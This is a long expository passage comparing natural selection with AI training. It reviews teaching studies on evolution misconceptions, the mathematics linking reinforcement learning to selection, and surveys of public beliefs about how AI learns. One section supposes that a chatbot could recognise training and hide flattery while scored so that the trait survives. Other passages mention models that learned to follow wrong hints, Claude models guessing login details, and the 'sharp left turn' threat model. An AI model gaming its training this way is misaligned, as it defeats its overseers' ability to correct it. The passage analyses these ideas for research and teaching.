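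In *The impact of direct challenges to student endorsement of teleological reasoning*, Wingert, Bassett and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce students' tendency to explain evolution by purpose. During a semester-long course on evolution and health, students learned what teleological reasoning is, corrected purpose statements in quizzes, and looked for them in their reading and in one another's remarks. The class also discussed acceptable uses of purpose language. For instance, a textbook sentence saying that adaptations "evolve to" promote health only if this leads to more surviving offspring was a fair summary of selection. Kampourakis recommends teaching this distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

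Among the 48 students who completed the surveys, average agreement with false purpose statements fell from 3.0 to 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average score on the 14 Inventory questions that did not involve purpose rose from 9.0 to 10.3. A control group of 26 students, who were taking the same professor's course in human physiology, showed no significant change on either measure. That course did not specifically teach evolution, so the comparison shows that a course on evolution improves understanding of evolution, but not whether challenging the purpose statements added anything. Students had also chosen their own courses, and the final survey took place in the last week of term.

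Agreement with purpose statements fell in 46 of the 48 students, but Inventory scores rose in only 31 and fell in 11. After weeks of marking purpose statements as wrong, some students may have learned to spot the wording without understanding selection any better. Wingert and colleagues also found that agreement with purpose statements at the end of the course did not predict final Inventory scores after they controlled for earlier scores and other factors. This conflicts with what Barnes and colleagues found, but a study of 48 students could miss a moderate effect.

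### Explaining why people make the mistake

The best-controlled trial is also the most recent. Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen (2026), in *Explaining “Why” Matters*, randomly assigned 127 American elementary school teachers to three versions of a short online course. All of them watched an animated version of the pilosa story, and they differed only in one later segment:

- The control group saw about three minutes of general advice, including a reminder that pupils often have wrong ideas about natural selection.
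- The refutation group saw about ten minutes, with examples of pupils explaining evolution by need or purpose and a correction of each one.
- The third group saw the same examples and corrections, plus about seven minutes on why people make this mistake. The video said that purpose explanations feel natural from early childhood, and that an explanation can therefore seem convincing without being right.

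The near-transfer test was the children's test with a new animal. Across all three groups, the share of teachers who explained the change correctly rose from 32% to 71%, and the share expressing a misconception fell from 59% to 24%. The groups did not differ significantly, so correcting mistakes was not detectably more effective than the story on this test.

For far transfer, the teachers answered 15 Inventory questions about finches and lizards.

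| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Refutation | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Refutation and the reason for the mistake | 7.9 | 10.7 |

After adjusting for earlier scores, the third group finished 1.7 points above the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The refutation group finished 0.8 points above the control group, which could easily be chance. The third group's 0.9-point lead over the refutation group could also be chance, so the trial does not show that explaining the mistake works better than correcting it. It supports the full package over general advice, but does not show which part of the package mattered.

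The third group also spent longer on the lesson, which may explain its advantage. Elgamal and colleagues reply that extra time should have improved the near-transfer results too. But the near-transfer test only sorted each teacher into one of two categories, so with about 42 teachers per group it could have missed a modest benefit that the other test detected. The video may also have taught people to be suspicious of answers that mention needs, which would help on a multiple-choice test with many such answers. The teachers took the final tests straight after the course, so the study didn't test whether the advantage lasted.

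Even if the result holds up, it will not settle whether people explain things by purpose by default, because a warning about purpose explanations could help them either way.

### What carries over to another subject

The main result of the storybook studies is that most people from about age seven upwards can explain an unfamiliar case after a short lesson that covers every causal step. Two research groups found this using different stories and questions, and it appeared in laboratories, in a classroom and on playgrounds. The result is strong enough to guide teaching in another subject. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because control groups were missing, but the gains were too large and too quick to be explained by practice alone. There is good evidence that the learning lasts for one to three months, though it comes from small groups.

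The evidence for the other ingredients is weaker. Explaining why people make a mistake is promising, but only one trial supports it. No trial has shown that refutation, analogy or simulation adds anything to a good explanation. Telling the complete story may also matter less than the storybooks' makers suppose, since none of these researchers compared a full story with an equally long one that left out a step.

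These lessons and the tests that followed them covered only evolution, so they provide no evidence that a child who understands how pilosas evolved will understand another process that works by repeated small changes, such as training an AI model. Even within evolution, the kindergartners could not reliably apply what they had learned from an example about food to one about camouflage. A teacher of another subject could reasonably copy the method, but would have to explain that subject's own steps from the beginning.

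## How far training resembles natural selection

Research on how people understand evolution can help predict how they will misread AI training only if the two processes are alike in the relevant ways. For one very simple learning rule, the likeness is mathematically exact. Training a language model is much less like the evolution of a species, and because of some of the differences, certain claims that are wrong about evolution are correct about AI.

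### An exact match in a simple case

In the 1950s, R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller developed a mathematical theory of learning in which rewarded actions become more probable. A simple version, named after the economist John G. Cross, is among the oldest methods of reinforcement learning, according to *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024). The learner chooses among several actions, each with its own probability, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. If an action with probability *p* earns reward *r*, its probability rises by *r*(1 − *p*). The probability of every other action falls by *r* times its current value, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

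Suppose that action A always earns 0.8, action B always earns 0.4, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Half the time it chooses A, and A's probability rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The other half of the time it chooses B, and A's probability falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. On average, A's probability changes by

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The same reasoning works for any number of actions. With probability *p* the learner chooses A, and A's probability rises by *r*(1 − *p*). Whenever it chooses another action, which has probability *q* and reward *s*, A's probability falls by *sp*. The average change is therefore

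*p* × *r*(1 − *p*) − *p* × (sum of *qs* over the other actions) = *p*(*r* − mean *r*),

because *pr* plus that sum is the average reward. In the example, the average reward is 0.6, and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) is again 0.10.

Natural selection follows almost the same formula. If a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and its members leave *w* offspring on average, its share in the next generation is *pw* / mean *w*. The change is

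*p*(*w* − mean *w*) / mean *w*.

With the same numbers, this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.17. For the brown beetles described earlier, it is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.44, or about 0.07, which is the rise from 20% to 27%.

The formulas differ only in that the one for selection divides by the mean, which affects the speed of change but not its direction. Halving both rewards in the example would reduce the rise in A's probability to 0.05, whereas the share would still rise by 0.17 if both variants left half as many offspring, just as hungrier birds made no difference to the spread of brown beetles.

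This is a match between averages, and a single learner can stray far from the average. After one choice, A's probability is either 0.9 or 0.3, never 0.6. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a single learner's path approaches the path given by the replicator equation, which describes selection in evolutionary game theory, as the learner's steps shrink towards zero. They presented the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of that theory.

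Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, limits the match to any fixed, finite stretch of time. Over a longer period, luck can decide the outcome. Because B's reward is above zero, choosing B makes B more likely to be chosen again, even though A is better. With full-sized steps, the learner in the example has about a 22% chance of choosing B on its first try and never choosing A. With steps a tenth as large, the chance of that sequence is less than one in a million. Small populations can similarly lose useful variants by chance.

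A large group has the same effect as small steps, because individual luck averages out. Soma and colleagues point out that one list of numbers can describe either a learner's probabilities or the shares of different types in a population. Their main example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a nest site. Scouts that find a better site dance for longer, and other bees visit the site advertised by the first dance they happen to see. In a simplified model of this behaviour, the share of bees favouring each site follows the selection formula, including the division by the mean. The swarm learns which site is best, although no bee compares the sites. The model leaves out some of what real bees do, such as inhibiting one another's dances.

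Cross's rule has no counterpart to mutation, so an action whose probability reaches zero never returns. Garrido-Merchán describes another learning rule that keeps the learner exploring. Its formula combines selection with a term that pushes all the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare variants.

The resemblance also holds in cases where neither process improves anything. In rock-paper-scissors, the best choice depends on what everyone else is playing. When Garrido-Merchán starts the replicator equation with 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, the three shares cycle indefinitely while the average score stays at zero. Christie and colleagues described similar feedback in nature.

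A language model produces all its responses with the same weights, so training can't make one response more likely without also affecting many others. GRPO compares each attempt with the group average, which resembles the *r* − mean *r* in Cross's formula, but the proof does not extend to a network of this kind.

### Skinner's parallel

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape animal behaviour, had drawn the same parallel without using equations. A hungry pigeon does various things, and whatever it does just before food arrives becomes more frequent. Skinner argued that consequences select behaviour during an animal's life much as they select inherited traits over many generations. In 1981 he grouped these two processes with a third, the spread of practices within a culture, and called all three selection by consequences.

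Skinner thought that people had been slow to accept both ideas because the ideas conflict with established views. "Selection replaces purpose, for example," he wrote in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11* (2019). If he was right, people should also resist explanations of AI behaviour based on selection. But research on how students understand evolution supports him only in part, since many overlook variation within a species whether or not they are looking for a purpose. "Replaces" may also be too strong, because a chatbot that learned through reward to flatter may also have come to seek approval.

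### What the Price equation adds

George Price published a more general equation for evolutionary change in 1970. It divides any change in the average trait of a population into two parts:

change in average trait = selection term + transmission term.

The selection term measures how much members with more of the trait increased as a share of the population. It is the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. The transmission term measures how much the trait changed within members or between parents and their offspring.

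The equation separates Darwin's explanation from the transformational view. When birds eat more green beetles than brown ones and young beetles have their parents' colour, the whole change in colour is in the selection term. If every beetle turned a little browner and all of them survived equally well, the whole change would be in the transmission term.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods in a common form. A force pushes towards better performance, and a metric determines how far that force moves each trait or weight. Further terms cover momentum and random noise. In natural selection the metric is the variation in the population, so if every beetle is green, selection cannot make the population browner, however useful brown would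 be. Plain gradient descent needs no such variation, because it moves any weight for which the slope isn't zero.

The shared form is not evidence that selection and training work alike. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis", because it follows from rearranging the definition of a change in an average. It would also fit a basketball team whose players all grew taller over the summer. The law is useful because it makes clear what is changing.

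How much of the change in AI training is selection depends on what one counts as the population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible responses as the population. A flattering response is flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero and reinforcement learning is entirely selection among responses. If one counts networks instead, the population has only one member, so there is nothing to select among and the whole change is in the transmission term. Both descriptions of the same training step are correct.

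Soubki and colleagues tested their version on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained three models at each of several levels of hint accuracy, then gave them new questions with wrong hints. When the training hints had been right half the time, one of the three models followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and at 90%, two of the three did. For models trained at 25% or below, or without hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers.

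The researchers call such a trait a hitchhiker, because it spreads although the reward does not target it. The results make sense because, before a model can do arithmetic, copying hints earns more reward than guessing, even though copying was not part of the reward formula. The example question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time, while copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward.

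The Price equation reproduced the measured change in hint-following to within 0.016 on a measure with a maximum of 1. This match is a good check on the calculations, but the equation has to hold if the researchers measure its terms correctly. Soubki and colleagues accept that it accounts for past changes and cannot forecast where training will lead.

### Random mutations and calculated steps

Mutations occur whether or not they would help, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) found that this difference matters less than one might expect. They studied a procedure that adds a small random number to each weight in a network, keeps the new weights if the error has not risen, and otherwise restores the old ones.

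The earlier example, in which a single weight *w* starts at 0 and the error is lowest at 3, shows why this works. A small random change is equally likely to raise or lower *w*. Raising *w* reduces the error, so the procedure keeps the changes that raise it and rejects those that lower it. The weight drifts towards 3, even though the procedure never calculates the slope.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that when the random mutations are very small, the average of many independent runs follows a version of gradient descent in which the length of each step doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. If the procedure also accepts some harmful mutations, according to a standard rule from physics, the average follows ordinary gradient descent. The researchers checked this with a network of 7,489 weights that learned to reproduce a simple wave. The average of 100 randomly mutating networks was almost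 identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the two no longer matched.

Gradient descent is still far more efficient than random mutation. By Whitelam and colleagues' formula, the average progress from one attempted mutation is about 0.4/√*N* of the mutation's size, where *N* is the number of weights. That is about 0.5% for their network and less than a millionth for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 379 billion weights. Most of a random change to so many weights is wasted, while gradient descent uses the slope for all of them at once.

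The procedure is also a very simplified form of evolution, in which a single network competes only with its own previous state. A species, by contrast, contains many variants at once, sexual reproduction mixes them, and some mutations have large effects. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight. It calculates each step from the slope of the error at the current weights, so a step is "directed" only in that it should reduce the present error. The calculation does not take into account any ability the model might have later.

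Reinforcement learning is closer to mutation and selection because a model's attempts vary partly at random, but unlike mutations, the attempts draw on earlier learning. For example, a model that has already learned some mathematics will mostly try sensible calculations.

### Mistakes about evolution that can be true of AI

Training changes an individual AI model, whereas natural selection does not turn individual beetles brown, as a student might mistakenly think. The model can improve without other networks being eliminated. Developers sometimes train several versions and keep the best, which is selection among models, but this accounts for little of what a model learns.

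Design explanations are also partly true of AI, because people choose the objective and the data, so animal breeding is a closer parallel than natural selection. Darwin wrote that a breeder who selects for one feature "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Soubki and colleagues give the example of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Belyaev's intention explains the tameness but not the other changes, just as a developer's wish for correct arithmetic explains why a model learned to calculate but not why it copies wrong hints.

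The largest departure from biology is that a model might recognise that it is in training and act to affect the result. This could work because, in Cross's formula, the average change in an action's probability is proportional to *p*, so reward and penalty have almost no direct effect on an action the learner almost never takes. Suppose a chatbot has come to seek approval through flattery and can tell that its trainers penalise flattery. If it gives only frank answers while they are scoring it, there is no flattery to penalise, and the flattery could return later. The protection would be incomplete, because training on frank answers changes weights that the flattering answers also depend on.

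A model's wants could influence its own training, so "it wanted to" may sometimes be part of a correct explanation. Animals influence selection too, but not on purpose. Soubki and colleagues describe an experiment in which a biologist glued extra feathers to the tails of some male African widowbirds, and those males attracted more mates. Female preferences can thus make long tails spread, but a female does not choose a mate in order to change the tails of later generations. Similarly, a beetle cannot hide its colour from selection in order to pass it on.

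### The dispute over human evolution

Some AI researchers use human evolution to predict what AI systems will do. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people now use contraception. Selection also produced brains that built cities and computers within a few thousand years. By analogy, these researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working.

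Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI training lacks. Selection changes a species' genes only slightly in each generation, while every brain learns constantly. Assuming two updates a second for twenty years, Pope estimates that a brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps per generation. Pope says that other animals' learning is lost when they die. Some animals do learn from one another, so the loss is not total. Once humans could use culture to pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge would have built up about 100,000 times faster than through biological evolution. AI training has no such loss to eliminate, because gradient descent directly changes the weights that hold a model's knowledge and keeps the changes.

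Pope also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal in a new environment. Genes build a brain, which then learns from its own rewards and experiences. A person born today is a new learner with different experiences, so comparing modern people with their ancestors is like comparing two training runs. The same objection weakens the comparison between an AI model and a neutered cat that hunts, since cats also learn during their lives. The CoinRun agent is a better example, because researchers trained one network and then tested the same network on new levels.

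Pope concludes from these differences that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the pace of AI development, even as an illustration. Critics reply that this goes too far. They argue that if people had turned out to care above all about having descendants, that would have looked like evidence that systems adopt the objective that shaped them, so the opposite result should be some evidence that they don't.

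Critics also argue that AI systems helping to build their successors would resemble humans passing on knowledge through culture. Pope agrees that this could speed up progress, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture caused. Finally, critics worry that if people's aims depend so heavily on their individual experiences, a model's aims may depend just as heavily on the details of its training.

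Other writers draw optimistic conclusions from the same analogy. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because intelligence greatly increased humans' reproductive success instead of driving them to extinction. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, selection favours particular traits, and the number of offspring measures only how strongly it favours them. In the beetle example, selection favoured brown, and the beetles became brown. On this view, if the analogy holds, AI systems should mostly do what training selected them to do.

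An analogy that supports opposite forecasts is weak evidence for any of them. The critics are right that human evolution is some evidence, since it is one case in which creatures developed aims that differ from the reproductive success that selection favored. But it provides no good estimate of how often gradient descent will produce such a difference, or how serious the difference will be.

### Six predictions

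The research on evolution is more useful for the separate question of how people explain AI training. That research and the differences described above lead to six predictions.

1. People will credit learned behaviour to written instructions. They know that engineers make software, and for most software it is true that somebody wrote down what it should do. Developers do give chatbots some written instructions, so the mistake is to assume that a particular habit must come from one. Asked why a chatbot flatters users, many people should answer that somebody programmed it to. The prediction fails if most of them mention examples or feedback instead.

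2. People will take the training objective for the model's own goal. They will say, for instance, that a chatbot trained on human ratings wants high ratings, much as people say that animals want to spread their genes. The evidence for this prediction is mixed, because Davenport and Coley found that people can accept a purpose without assuming that anybody intended it. A good test would describe a case like CoinRun and ask what the agent will do when the coin moves.

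3. People will explain changes in a model's behaviour by its wants. Need explanations are among the commonest mistakes about evolution, and a chatbot invites them more than a beetle does, because it can talk about what it likes. Since such an explanation may occasionally be right, researchers should count it as a mistake only where they know how the behaviour arose, or where people offer the want in place of any account of training.

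4. Expertise will reduce these errors without ending them. Many of Nehm and Schonfeld's biology students still held misconceptions after their lessons, and even professional scientists accepted some false purpose statements when they had plenty of time. The relevant expertise is knowledge of how training works, which frequent users of chatbots may not have. If experts made as many of these errors as beginners, or none at all, the prediction would be wrong.

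5. Short lessons on the mechanism will help. The storybook studies suggest that a lesson should go through every causal step, from varied responses to scores to small changes in the weights. People who have had such a lesson should be able to explain a new behaviour that it did not mention. A lesson about evolution alone should help much less.

6. The transformational view will do little harm. It is a serious mistake about species, but a network really does change as a whole. People who think that individual beetles turn brown should therefore be no worse at explaining AI training than other people who know equally little about AI. The view could still mislead them in smaller ways. They might assume that a chatbot's weights change whenever somebody talks to it, or that a network improves through use, as a muscle does, without any score to determine what counts as better.

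## Surveys and classroom studies of how people think AI learns

About a third of American adults think AI learned to write from rules that programmers wrote. This fits the prediction that people will attribute learned behaviour to written instructions, although a slightly larger group knows that AI learned from existing text. Both figures come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults, weighted to match the national population, by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed their published data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

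| Question | Answer | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does AI do when it answers? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses what words should come next (correct) | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
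| | Passes on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Altogether, 56% chose an answer in which people had put the knowledge in by hand, either as rules or as answers. The choice saying that people typed in answers is partly right, because developers do train models on example solutions, some of which people write. The correct answer is also incomplete, because it describes only pretraining, and none of the main choices mentioned reward. The question was also about writing in general, and someone who knows that a chatbot learned from text can still think that somebody programmed it to flatter users.

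Only 28% correctly answered that AI predicts words when it responds, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among the four answers. People were not guessing at random, though, because 45% chose the database and only 6% the hidden human. Some may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, which do look things up but still compose their answers by predicting tokens. Since 39% knew that AI had learned from text and 28% knew that it predicts words, at least 11% of the sample knew what AI had learned from but not what it had learned to do.

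Using chatbots seems to teach people little about this. Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know that AI learned from text, but only 27% of regular users knew that it predicts words, and 44% chose the database. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar pattern in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Of those who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, and the whole sample got 48%.

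People know more about chatbots' mistakes than about what causes them. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% rejected the idea that AI connected to the internet never makes things up. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system made up, and 21% thought it meant that AI creates images in its mind. That question partly tests vocabulary. But even someone who has often noticed a chatbot's mistakes may conclude only that its database contains errors.

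### Whether AI does only what people tell it to do

None of these surveys included a direct question about where an AI system's aims come from. The closest question came from Eom and colleagues, who asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." About 42% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed, and 25% did neither. All respondents had first read that generative AI creates content by learning patterns from existing data. Many people evidently see no conflict between an AI system learning from data and doing only what it is told.

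There may be no conflict, depending on what they meant. A person might agree because a chatbot waits for a prompt, or because it usually follows instructions. They would be mistaken about training only if they thought that a human specified each of the chatbot's behaviours. For example, nobody told the Claude models that guessed login details to do that.

In the same survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful consequences that nobody intended, so at least 11% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, because a system that does exactly what it is told can still cause accidents if the instructions are bad. Agreeing that AI will have unintended consequences therefore doesn't show that someone knows training can give a system a goal that nobody chose.

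The polling company Verasight asked about intentions more directly in *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 poll of 353 American adults. Of those polled, 37% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it does not, and 16% were unsure. The margin of error was almost seven points, so there is some doubt about which view is more common. Verasight also did not ask where the intentions came from, so people would answer yes whether they thought programmers gave the assistant the aim of pleasing customers or thought it picked up that aim during training.

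Journalists and researchers often write that AI models think, decide or want things, and critics worry that this misleads readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such wording. They recruited American adults online, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Another read the same articles with the human-like wording removed, so that this sentence was about the mechanisms behind the models. Two more groups read about recommendation systems, with and without human-like wording, and a fifth read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. The final sample was 815 people, after the researchers excluded those who did badly on a reading test.

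The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors, and was unclear on the other. One session of reading was enough to change some opinions, though, because the warnings did make people think worse of AI's effect on society and trust safety testing less.

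This is good evidence against a large immediate effect on those opinions. It is less relevant to how people explain AI behaviour, because Hou and colleagues did not ask how AI learns or whether it has aims. A reader could come to believe that a chatbot wants approval without changing their mind about doctors. The most relevant measure was whether humans might lose control of AI. For language models alone, the effect of wording on this measure was inconclusive, and even the warnings did not clearly change it. Participants had also been reading about AI for years, so one more article in either style may have had little effect.

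### How the choice of answers affects the results

People can answer a survey question about how AI learns to write even if they have never thought about it before. Some of the 33% who chose programmers' rules probably already believed that answer, while others may have picked it because it sounded sensible. Nehm and Schonfeld's results suggest that tests on evolution have the same problem.

Survey wording can also combine ideas that people might want to keep apart. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), researchers asked children how a chatbot designed for their age group answers questions, and let them tick more than one answer. Of the 40 ticks, 24 went to "a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers". Only five went to an answer that mentioned the internet as well as smart people programming the chatbot and giving it the answers. These counts don't clearly show that the children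 favoured learning over programming, because the popular answer describes the chatbot as a program, and a child who thought somebody had programmed it could have ticked that one.

Researchers disagree on which answers are better. *Ask Me Anything* treats the answer about programming and the internet as a sign of more comprehensive understanding, while Mishra counted programmers' rules as an error.

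Scoring can also make people seem to know more than they do. *Survey highlights emerging divide over artificial intelligence* (Schumann, 2025) describes an earlier round of the Rutgers survey, from late 2024. Nearly 4,800 people marked eight statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, or said they were not sure. The 23% who got at least five right counted as having high knowledge. Because five of the statements were false, a person who knew nothing about AI but distrusted every statement could have joined that group.

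Open questions avoid suggesting answers, and they are practical even in large surveys. For Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 5,119 adults named the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and researchers sorted the replies. Chatbots came first with 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. For *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 195 pupils described in their own words how they thought AI works. Pollsters could ask a similar open question about how a chatbot learns. Giving half of a sample the open question and the other half the fixed answers would show how many people mention programmers' rules without a prompt.

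### A list of misconceptions

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects mistaken beliefs from public debate, research and official policies:

- Language models only predict the next word.
- They produce the average of what is on the internet.
- They only memorise their training data.
- They remember everything a user tells them, or nothing at all.
- Training on human preferences puts a removable filter on a neutral model.
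- They think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

Lin argues that each belief exaggerates something true. Language models do predict the next word, for instance, which counted as the correct answer in the Searchlight survey. Lin thinks people go wrong when they treat this as a complete description, because later training changes which words the model predicts, and a model connected to other software can use its predictions to take actions. The children's most popular answer, that a chatbot learns from questions and answers, needs a similar qualification to the belief about memory. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it, although the product may store notes about a user separately.

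The belief in a removable filter is the most relevant to training. People who hold it imagine that a chatbot's manners and refusals are rules on top of an otherwise neutral model. Lin points out that training on human preferences changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. A chatbot may also have filters, and Lin uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of both. In the official app, software on the company's servers follows written instructions to interrupt answers on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But the model also refuses such questions because of its training. Since its weights are public, outside groups have retrained or edited it to answer them while keeping most of its other abilities. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell a trained refusal from a filter.

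Lin also examined the AI policies of three academic publishers: the American Psychological Association, the Association for Psychological Science, and SAGE. Their wording reflected five of the six misconceptions. The exception was the removable filter, because the policies contain little about this stage of training.

The list is based on argument and earlier research, so it gives no estimate of how many people hold each belief. It also leaves out the mistake of assuming that a model wants whatever its training rewarded. The closest entry is the belief that models think like humans. Lin would reserve words such as "desire" for carefully specified roles in how a system works. That caution is sensible for chatbots that say they like things, but it allows for learned goals such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, which researchers can specify and test.

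### What children say in their own words

Some children credit an AI system's abilities to its programmers even when they aren't choosing from a list of answers. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), researchers asked children in grades 3 to 8 about AI solving logic puzzles made of blocks. A third-grader said that AI can solve them "because they are coded to be able to". A fourth-grader thought that "if the people who program it can, AI can do it too." On that view, a model could never do something its programmers cannot. Other children thought the answers came from the internet, much as many adults think they come from a database. One fifth-grader said that AI could not use logic alone but could solve a puzzle by connecting to similar ones online.

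These remarks are better evidence than ticked boxes that people hold such beliefs, but a handful of quotations cannot show how common the beliefs are. Interviewing children in groups of friends probably makes them more willing to talk, but it also lets them adopt a friend's answer. For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a researcher interviewed 28 children aged six to twelve about smart speakers, mostly in groups of three who got on well.

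Children who know that a machine learns may still overlook what somebody has to teach it. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024), children designed machines that a user would train with examples, but often assumed that the machines would have abilities without anyone training them. This was partly reasonable, since all the children expected the machine to arrive with some earlier training that they could add to, much as developers build on a pretrained language model. The children also expected their machines to make mistakes, such as reacting too often or failing to react when they should.

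### Lessons in which learners train a model

In *ARtonomous*, Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues (2022) taught reinforcement learning to 15 pupils aged 11 to 14 in 90-minute video calls. All had programmed before and had some experience with robots, and seven joined through an email list for employees of a large technology company. Even so, most knew little about machine learning. At the start, six said it involved a machine getting better on its own, and five mentioned data or experience.

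A five-minute animation explained rewards and penalties, first by showing a dog being trained and then a robot. Three times, each pupil watched a simulated school bus try to follow a route, looked for its mistakes, and chose a practice track to correct them. Real training would have taken hours, so the researchers had trained a model in advance for every combination of tracks and loaded the one that matched the pupil's choices.

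After the lesson, six of the 15 pupils gave a full definition of reinforcement learning, which included inputs, actions, rewards and improvement. Fourteen said that the system learns from rewards, penalties or experience. The pupils also judged whether eight robot tasks were each better suited to reinforcement learning or to ordinary code, and got 85% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results are encouraging for such a short lesson, but the study had no comparison group, and pupils less interested in robots might have done worse.

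A pupil can give a full definition and still have a mistaken idea of what the system wants. A 12-year-old who mentioned all four elements said that points let the machine know what it did wrong, "so that it can try to do the right thing next time." A 13-year-old gave the example of a student who does their homework because the teacher punished them the day before. A student may well do homework to avoid another punishment, but in the training described earlier, a penalty changes the weights whether or not the system wants to avoid it. The dog in the animation may have encouraged this confusion, because dogs do want treats. Or the pupils may just have been using everyday words for a process they understood. Dietz and colleagues did not ask the follow-up questions that would settle this.

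The pupils were also good at working out why a robot failed. Dietz and colleagues described a robot that could take a wide right turn but not the tight left turn after it, and every pupil suggested a sensible practice track. This robot failed because it lacked an ability, so a robot that drove well but to the wrong place would have better tested whether the pupils understood that training can produce an unintended goal. The reward formula was also built into the software, so the pupils could not write one and see it go wrong.

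Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, tried a similar approach with language models. (Nicolas Pope is not the Pope who criticised comparisons between AI and human evolution.) For homework, first-year students in a Finnish university computing course trained a tiny language model in their web browsers. They chose the training texts, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and within minutes the model's output went from random characters to fairly coherent text. One version of the model had four million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model.

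162 students explained in their own words, before and after the homework, why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of mistaken causes, such as a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The course had not yet covered machine learning, so the homework most likely caused the change. Pope and Tedre's statistical test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, but even with a more suitable test, chance would not plausibly explain such a large increase.

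The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training a model and how much from a week of thinking about the question. Some of the new explanations may also fit the tiny model better than a commercial chatbot. Students often wrote that the training data was too small, as they had just seen with the tiny model, but a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main reason a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens makes things up. Most students still did not mention training data afterwards, though some gave other reasonable answers, such as the role of chance in a model's predictions.

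The homework covered only prediction, so the students did not see reward change a model's behaviour, and the question was about errors. The lesson that bad data leads to bad answers is true and useful, but a model can also pick up an unintended goal from data with no errors, as the CoinRun agent did.

University students of machine learning make subtler mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, list misunderstandings from their own courses about overfitting, which happens when a model does well on its training examples but much worse on new ones. The most common mistake was to look for overfitting in the training error alone, without comparing it with the error on examples kept out of training. Some students thought that 10,000 examples were enough to rule out overfitting, and others thought that it could not happen in reinforcement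 learning. A few proposed to fix it by changing how they divided the examples between training and testing.

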